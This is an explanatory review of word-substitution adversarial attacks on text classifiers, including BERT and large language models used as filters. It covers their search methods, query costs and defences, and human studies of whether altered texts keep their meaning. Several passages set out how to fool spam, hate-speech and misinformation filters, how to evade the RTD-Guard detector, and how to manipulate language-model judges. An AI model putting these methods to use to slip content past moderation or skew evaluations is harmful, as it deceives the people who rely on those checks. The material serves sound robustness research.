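An attacker cannot test every possible change to a text. A text of W words, each with T possible replacements, has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, or about 7 × 10²⁰ for 20 words with 10 replacements each. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compares the main shortcuts on two kinds of model and three datasets. Plain greedy search tests every replacement for every word at each step and keeps the best resulting text. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best texts, eight in this study. Particle swarm optimisation moves a population of altered texts towards the best versions found so far. The table gives each method's results against BERT on Yelp, with candidate replacements from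 counter-fitted vectors.

| Search method | Success rate | Queries per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 |
| Importance ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 189 |
| PWWS ranking | 35.3% | 259 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 |
| Plain greedy search | 39.5% | 810 |
| Beam search | 42.7% | 5,546 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 |

Beam search and particle swarm were the most successful overall. Yoo and colleagues recommend one of these for short texts. For long texts or when time is limited, they recommend importance ranking, because the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the text's length, while for greedy and beam search it grows with the square of the length. The genetic algorithm usually needed more queries than beam search and succeeded less often.

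The source of replacement words affected the success rate more than the search method did. With ranking by deletion, the success rate on Yelp was 33.7% with the counter-fitted vectors, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units. The constraints also differed somewhat between the three, so the gap is not due to the word lists alone.

### Does training on altered texts help?

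In the TextFooler paper, adversarial training with altered texts that had fooled BERT raised after-attack accuracy on MR from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 7,382 altered texts from TextFooler and found no significant change. They also trained five models on each dataset from different random starting points, and robustness varied a lot between the models and even between stages of training. They suggest that the earlier gain may have come from a single lucky run.

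The method seems to work better when the attack generates new texts as the model changes. Morris and colleagues did this in the original TextAttack experiments, using an LSTM trained on 3,000 sentences from film reviews. Training against TextFooler raised accuracy under that attack from 2.2% to 29.6% but lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 77.3% to 61.9%. Training against DeepWordBug for 75 passes through the data lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences by only about four points. It raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 23.5% to 44.7% and, more surprisingly, accuracy under TextFooler to 13.4%.

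Hauser and colleagues looked for a cheaper method. They noticed that attacks tend to introduce words that the classifier has rarely seen. On AG's News, the median word that TextFooler replaced had occurred 736 times in the training data, and its replacement only 18 times. Their data augmentation therefore shows the classifier such words during training, without running an attack. For each training text, it uses the gradient to find important words, up to 40% of the text, and replaces each with a neighbour from the counter-fitted vectors. It chooses a replacement v for the word w from the candidate set C with probability

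p(v) = (1 − cos(w, v)) / Σᵤ (1 − cos(w, u)),  summing over all u in C

This favours the less similar neighbours, as the attacks do. If three candidates have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, their probabilities are 11%, 33% and 56%.

In a second step, when the classifier is in use, the defence makes eight copies of each incoming text and replaces 40% of the words in each with random neighbours, leaving stop words alone. It then adds up the classifier's scores for each label across the eight copies and picks the label with the highest total. An attack finds a particular combination of words that flips the label, and random replacements tend to break it up.

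| Defence | Accuracy, AG's News | TextFooler success, AG's News | Accuracy, Yelp | TextFooler success, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.0% | 97.3% | 90.5% |
| Training on altered texts collected once | 94.3% | 56.2% | 96.7% | 95.1% |
| Training on altered texts generated continually | 92.8% | 34.5% | 95.9% | 59.5% |
| Augmentation | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Augmentation and averaging | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |

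Training on AG's News took about five and a half hours with augmentation and 160 hours with continual generation. On Yelp, Hauser and colleagues stopped the continual method early to save computing time, so its result may be too low. A single collection of altered texts helped on AG's News but had no effect on Yelp, which fits the mixed results on MR.

Only the fall from 85% to 52% is a real test, because TextFooler attacked the augmented model directly. For the further fall to 4%, Hauser and colleagues generated the altered texts against the model without averaging, then checked how many still fooled it once averaging was switched on. A real attacker would query the whole system and look for texts that survive the averaging. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect such an attack to remain difficult because the random copies would make it harder to find the right words. However,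 an attacker could submit the same text several times to average out the randomness. The defence also had an advantage because it used the same word vectors and similarity threshold as the attack.

### Detection and guarantees

A detector leaves the classifier as it is and tries to flag altered texts. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use a part of ELECTRA, a language model whose training resembles the detection of word-replacement attacks. During that training, one network replaces some of the words in a text with plausible alternatives, and a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell which words are replacements. RTD-Guard uses the finished discriminator without further training:

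1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The detector masks the few tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. It queries the classifier with the text before and after masking, and squares the change in the probability of the label first predicted.
4. If the result exceeds a threshold, it flags the text as altered.

In an invented example, the classifier gives an altered review a probability of 0.60 for "negative", and masking two suspicious words lowers this to 0.20. The score is the squared drop, 0.40² = 0.16. For an ordinary review that goes from 0.95 to 0.90, the score is 0.0025. The method relies on most attacks stopping as soon as the label flips, which leaves the altered text close to the boundary between labels.

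Zhu and colleagues report that RTD-Guard outperformed earlier detectors against four word-replacement attacks, with only two queries per text. One earlier kind of detector deletes each word in turn, which takes one query per word. But Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker targets only the classifier. RTD-Guard uses the discriminator from ELECTRA, which is public, so an attacker who knew about the detector could run the same discriminator and avoid the words it flags.

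Certified methods can guarantee that no permitted combination of replacements will change the label of a given text. Interval bound propagation, for example, takes the vectors of a word and all its permitted replacements and finds the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. It then calculates a range that must contain each later value in the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still above the highest possible score for any other, the text is certified. These ranges tend to grow from layer to layer, so the method can fail to certify texts whose label no permitted replacement would change. Hauser and colleagues noted in 2021 that it did not yet scale to large models and datasets. The guarantee covers only permitted replacements, so a misspelling or a rewritten sentence could still change the label.

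### Attacks with fewer queries

Importance ranking normally takes one query per word before the attack changes anything. Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*, use fewer queries by first removing whole sentences to find the one that matters most, and only then testing smaller pieces and single words. On IMDB, this lowered the average number of queries against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, from 425 to 362. The success rate fell from 99% to 98%, and the share of changed words rose from 7% to 9%. Against Llama 3, the method took 454 queries, more than the 430 for ordinary ranking. The paper's headline reduction of about 26% is a maximum, and its example of a fall from 484 queries to 362 compares the method with a weaker baseline than ordinary ranking.

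When queries are few, hard-label attacks can succeed more often than TextFooler. Guo and colleagues compared their hard-label attack, LBA, with TextFooler and four earlier hard-label attacks. All five hard-label attacks start with the same random replacements, so they have the same success rate but differ in how close they then get to the original text. LBA keeps proposing random changes. It favours positions where changes have flipped the label before, and texts that stay fluent and similar to the original. The table shows results against BERT with the smallest query limits.

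| Dataset | Query limit | TextFooler success | Hard-label success | Words changed by LBA | Words changed by best earlier hard-label attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| AG's News | 100 | 16.1% | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
| Yelp | 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| IMDB | 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |

TextFooler does badly here because it uses much of its allowance to rank words. The hard-label attacks change the classifier's prediction quickly but alter the text more, sometimes enough to change the correct label too. When ten volunteers labelled 50 of LBA's altered texts from each of two datasets, their labels matched the original on 90.6% of IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of MR sentences. Guo and colleagues don't report the volunteers' accuracy on unaltered texts, but many of the successes on MR are probably not adversarial examples.

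*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) runs three existing hard-label attacks in sequence, passing each text that one attack fails on to the next, because different attacks succeed on different texts. Chen and colleagues chose the sequence once, using BERT and 100 MR sentences, and reused it on other models and datasets. They allowed 1,000 queries per text, changes to at most 10% of the words and a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. Against DistilBERT, OASIS succeeded on 36.8% of AG's News items and 75.1% of Yelp reviews. The best single attack, which was the same on both datasets, succeeded on 32.5% and 73.9%. Attacks can still produce poor English under these stricter limits, as in one successful example printed in the paper, which begins "coldly are now two signs".

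### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify texts without training on labelled examples if the user describes the labels in a prompt. The newest models in the following tests (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) date from 2024, so the results may not hold for the much stronger models of late 2026.

Guo and colleagues attacked three such models with the smallest query limits, 50 for MR and 200 for Yelp. The success rates on MR were 96.6% against Vicuna, 89.6% against LLaMA 2 and 71.7% against GPT-4o. On Yelp they were 74.7%, 63.1% and 50.7%, in the same order. The paper calls the third model GPT-4o, but the full name it gives suggests a "mini" version. LBA changed about a fifth of the words to fool this model, more than it did for BERT.

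Chen and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 both with a prompt alone and after training on each task. OASIS succeeded on 60.4% of AG's News items with the prompt alone and 41.2% after training. On Yelp, it succeeded on 40.1% with the prompt alone and 64.2% after training, so task-specific training did not reliably protect the model.

Small edits made without a search rarely fool these models. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as filters for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. An existing attack that applied a fixed set of typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases succeeded on about 1% of texts at most. The researchers then had language models rewrite each text over several rounds, with feedback on whether the last version had fooled the filter. This succeeded on 47% to 97% of texts against GPT-4o and 61% to 100%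 against Llama-3-70B, depending on the task.

Those higher rates come from rewriting messages much more freely than word swaps allow. A rewritten insult may no longer be an insult, in which case letting it through is correct. Sultana and colleagues used a language model to score each rewrite's similarity to the original, but in a simpler version of their attack, Llama-3-70B gave high scores to many rewrites that kept only fragments of the original message.

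## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

An attack's success rate can include altered texts whose meaning has changed. The classifier's new label for such a text may be correct rather than a mistake. Automatic filters can't determine whether the meaning has changed, so researchers have asked people to read the texts. The attacks' own creators ran the first of these tests, which were small and had favourable results.

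### The attack papers' own tests

The TextFooler paper reports a human evaluation of 100 MR sentences that the attack had altered to fool an LSTM. Two native English speakers did each task. When the judges labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences, the labels of the two versions agreed in 92% of cases. The judges then compared each altered sentence with its original, scoring it 1 for "similar", 0.5 for "ambiguous" or 0 for "dissimilar", and the average score was 0.91.

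In the PWWS study, six workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, labelled 100 original texts and their altered versions from each of three experiments.

| Texts and target model | People, original texts | People, altered texts | Classifier, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-level CNN | 98.0% | 93.0% | 22.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 93.0% | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| AG's News, character-level CNN | 63.9% | 58.0% | 69.0% |

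People's accuracy fell by only five or six percentage points in each experiment, so most of the altered reviews kept their label. The news result is weaker evidence because the classifier still labelled 69% of the altered items correctly, so most of them were not adversarial examples. The workers also rated how likely it was that a machine had modified each text, but nobody asked them whether the meaning had changed.

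### A more direct question

Morris and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and highlighted the characters that differed. They objected to asking whether the two texts were "similar", because people may call passages similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful examples per attack and dataset, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark.

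TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. In one failure, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". On average, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer. In a separate test on MR, workers judged whether a sentence was real or computer-altered and were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

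Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, which uses TextFooler's search with stricter constraints. They asked workers whether replacing one word with another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to raise the minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9. They set the minimum sentence similarity at 0.98 in much the same way, with a different sentence encoder, and added the grammar checker LanguageTool. The table gives success rates against BERT, including those for versions of TFAdjusted that each lack one constraint.

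| Attack | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 86.6% | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| TFAdjusted | 10.6% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| TFAdjusted without the word-similarity threshold | 52.9% | 87.1% | 74.6% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence-similarity threshold | 28.7% | 45.0% | 22.9% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar checker | 11.6% | 15.0% | 5.8% |

(The same paper reports 91.1% for TextFooler on MR in its comparison of search methods, but the difference is small compared with the fall to 10.6%.) The average meaning rating rose from 3.37 to 4.18 on MR, from 3.41 to 4.06 on IMDB and from 3.05 to 3.94 on Yelp.

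The word-similarity threshold made the most difference. Without it, the attack did slightly better on IMDB than the original TextFooler, even though the sentence-similarity threshold was still 0.98. Changing a few words probably has little effect on the vector of a long review.

Some of TFAdjusted's successes look like genuine adversarial examples. Changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's label from negative to positive. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. However, workers in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted some replacements with similarity scores below the new thresholds, so 10.6% may understate how often a suitable alteration exists.

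### From single replacements to whole texts

Hauser and colleagues tested TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. For each attack, they showed workers 100 replacements, each highlighted in a short fragment of the text, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 their agreement that the change preserved the fragment's meaning. A replacement counted as acceptable if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). The workers' ratings made 24% of TextFooler's replacements acceptable, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

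Workers also rated pairs of words without any context, and PWWS averaged 3.83, almost the same as TextFooler's 3.88. In context, PWWS averaged 2.70 and TextFooler 3.47. PWWS's average fell more, as one would expect if many of its synonyms belong to the wrong sense of the word.

An altered text usually contains several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if all of them are acceptable. Let q be the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. The estimated share of valid attacks is then

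p(valid) ≈ Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, 0.24² or about 5.8% if it changes two, and 0.24³ or about 1.4% if it changes three. If 20% of attacks change one word, 30% change two and 50% change three, the estimated share of valid attacks is 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.30 × 0.058 + 0.50 × 0.014, or about 7%.

Real attacks often change more than one or two words. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training data, only 26% of the altered texts from Yelp and 11% of those from AG's News differed from the original by one or two words. They estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's attacks are valid, with slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE. They therefore claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

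The formula assumes that the replacements in a text are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is untrue. They think the real shares are probably even lower, partly because most of the attacks try to make the last replacement as mild as possible, which leaves the earlier ones worse than average. They also expect readers to be less willing to accept a text in which several words have changed.

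But dependence could also raise the share. Good replacements may cluster in certain texts, such as those whose important words have close synonyms. In the extreme case, 24% of TextFooler's three-word attacks would contain only acceptable replacements and the rest would contain none. Then 24% of the attacks would be valid instead of 1.4%, and about three quarters would still fail the test. Ratings of single replacements can't be used to work out where the true figure lies between these extremes.

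### Why the filters miss bad replacements

Chiang and Lee counted how many of the attacks' candidate words are synonyms in the right sense and found few. They also tested whether the filters can remove the other candidates.

To test the word-similarity filter, Chiang and Lee measured how well a threshold separates synonyms in the right sense from each kind of bad replacement. Their measure is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. Counter-fitted vectors scored 0.98 against antonyms, but only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.43 against other forms of the same word, such as "recommends" for "recommend". A score below 0.5 means these forms tend to have higher similarity to the original word than real synonyms do, so raising the threshold favours them.

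The sentence-similarity filter did worse. Chiang and Lee took news items that TextFooler had attacked, replaced one to ten of the attacked words with a single type of substitute, and compared the results with the originals using the Universal Sentence Encoder. Texts with antonyms scored about as high as texts with synonyms, and even random common words left the average similarity at roughly 0.8 or higher. The encoder gives similar vectors to texts that share most of their words, even when the remaining words change the meaning. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already exploited this weakness by attacking the filters themselves, swapping words for antonyms while keeping the similarity score as high as possible.

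Hauser and colleagues, by contrast, found that workers were more likely to accept replacements with higher similarity scores. The two findings are compatible because Hauser and colleagues pooled the replacements from all four attacks, and BAE and BERT-Attack often propose unrelated words. A similarity score can help remove such words even if it can't distinguish between senses of the same word. But a high sentence score doesn't guarantee an acceptable replacement. BAE has the strictest sentence threshold of the four attacks and the fewest acceptable replacements.

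TFAdjusted also introduces grammatical errors, because its high word-similarity threshold favours other forms of the same word, which are often ungrammatical. The grammar checker LanguageTool misses most of these errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found only 0.97 errors per item. Morris and colleagues report that TFAdjusted introduces no grammatical errors, but they counted only the errors that LanguageTool found.

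### Keeping the label but losing the meaning

For *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) surveyed 378 people about texts of up to 50 words from nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. All the altered texts had fooled the classifier. Each participant labelled five original texts and five altered versions of other texts, and guessed whether a person had written each one or a computer had altered it. They then compared four more altered texts with their originals and rated whether the meaning was the same, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The table shows their answers alongside Hauser and colleagues' ratings of single replacements.

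| Attack | Acceptable single replacements (Hauser and colleagues) | Correct labels | Meaning rating, 1 to 4 | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| None (original texts) | – | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

There were only two labels, so a participant who gave an altered text the wrong one agreed with the classifier. Participants gave the wrong label to about 45% of BAE's texts, compared with 11% of the originals, which suggests that many of BAE's successful attacks changed the text's sentiment. Of the four attacks, BAE also produced the texts least likely to arouse suspicion. Both results fit its method, which uses a language model to pick words that suit the sentence, whether or not they keep its meaning.

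TextFooler's 85.9% is not significantly different from the 88.8% for original texts, so the survey supports the TextFooler paper's claim that the attack usually preserves the label. But the survey's participants rated meaning as less well preserved than one would expect from the paper's similarity score of 0.91, with an average rating about halfway between "somehow" and "almost".

A text can keep its label but lose its exact meaning, so 85.9% correct labels are compatible with an estimate that only 4% of TextFooler's attacks preserve meaning. In an example from *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), TextFooler changed "dullest" to "neatest" in a film review. The changed phrase means nearly the opposite, but people who read the whole review still gave it the most negative rating possible.

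Dyrmishi and colleagues' meaning ratings apply to whole texts, so they don't depend on Hauser and colleagues' independence assumption. The ratings put the four attacks in the same order, but they can't confirm the 96% to 99% figure because an average rating doesn't show how many texts kept their meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues also chose similar numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts, which may not match what the attacks normally produce.

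### Can people do better than the programs?

Mozes and colleagues asked 43 online workers to attack a sentiment classifier. The workers could only replace single words in IMDB reviews and had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and showed its new prediction after each round of changes. The workers fooled the classifier on 48.8% of 170 reviews, compared with 99.4% for TextFooler and 43.0% for BAE.

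A second group of people rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. The sentiment was unchanged in only 58% of the workers' successes, compared with 93% of TextFooler's and 82% of BAE's. Among the successes that kept their sentiment, the workers' texts were about as natural as the programs'. The workers needed about 11 queries per success, compared with 515 for TextFooler, but the workers' figure excludes the queries used to highlight important words.

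People did worse than TextFooler at keeping the sentiment, which is surprising given their instructions. Mozes and colleagues suggest that replacing single words may be too restrictive even for people, and that attacks that rephrase whole passages might produce better examples. Still, the workers found an alteration that kept the sentiment for 28% of the reviews (58% of 48.8%).

BAE did much better here than in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, probably because IMDB reviews are long. Its successful alterations changed only about 4% of the words, and the rest of the review still made the sentiment clear. Mozes and colleagues also left out texts with an exactly neutral average rating, which may have raised the percentages for every attack.

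### Newer tests and language models as judges

Automatic scores and human judgements still disagree. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an entry in a competition to fool misinformation classifiers. The attack did well on automatic measures, but human evaluators found that 7% of its texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Its creators think that a masked language model's replacements changed the meaning and that deleting words produced much of the nonsense. Nearly all the evaluated texts targeted a classifier that had already been adversarially trained, which may have led the attack to make heavier changes.

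Some researchers still rely on similarity scores alone. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on language models that review scientific papers, treats scores above 0.98 for TextFooler and BERT-Attack as evidence that the texts kept their meaning. Because the attacks changed only about 7% to 14% of the words, the scores could be high even if those changes reversed an important claim.

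Guo and colleagues also used a language model as a judge, asking GPT-4o to label texts from five hard-label attacks and to indicate whether it fully understood them. It gave the correct label to 91.5% of original MR sentences but only 61% to 66% of the altered ones. The human volunteers did about as well (63% to 70%), though their texts came from runs with a larger query limit. On AG's News, GPT-4o correctly labeled 87% of the texts altered by LBA, Guo and colleagues' own attack, but marked only 16% as fully understood. Guo and colleagues do not report the second figure for the original texts, so some of the difficulty may not come from the attack.

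*perturber* (2026) describes a service that alters texts while trying to preserve their meaning. In its evaluation, the language model Llama-3.3-70B compared 313 pairs of texts and rated the meaning as the same for all formatting changes but only 74% of word-level changes. The evaluation also included edit distance, since a judge might approve two texts just because they are almost identical. Embedding similarity largely agreed with the model's ratings, but the changes ranged widely, from formatting to added context, so the test does not show that such scores can detect one wrong synonym.

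Language-model judges need to be checked against human judgments, because small changes to a text can be used to manipulate their evaluations too. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) cites several studies in which this happened.

### Which constraints matter

Researchers usually require an attack to preserve meaning because that should also preserve the correct label, but it doesn't always. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern from Early Modern English, where changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. More often, the meaning changes and the correct label stays the same, as in the film review with "neatest". A test of meaning therefore rejects many texts that the classifier should still have labelled correctly.

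The right constraints also depend on what real attackers want, as Chen, Gao and colleagues argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022). A spammer may only need a message that people can read, in which case obvious misspellings don't matter. Morris and colleagues mention people who share illegal copies of documents. Their readers know the file has been altered and don't mind as long as the content is the same. But someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar.

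An early survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), is stricter. It accepts texts with invalid words or faulty grammar only for making models more robust, because people and grammar checkers can easily spot the errors. But the errors matter only if someone checks the text or if they would put off the intended reader. A misspelled insult can still hurt, for example. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out, however, that phishing emails and false news have to convince people, so awkward wording can defeat their purpose.

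Whether a classifier appears robust can depend on whether altered texts must keep their meaning or only their label. Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest, because so few altered texts preserve meaning. They would rather see a success rate of 10% to 20% with valid examples than one of 80% to 90% with nonsensical words. But if altered texts only need to keep their label, Mozes and colleagues' results imply that TextFooler succeeded on roughly nine in ten of their long reviews. A sentiment classifier has still made a mistake if it mislabels a review that people recognise as hostile, even if the changes have altered some of the review's meaning.
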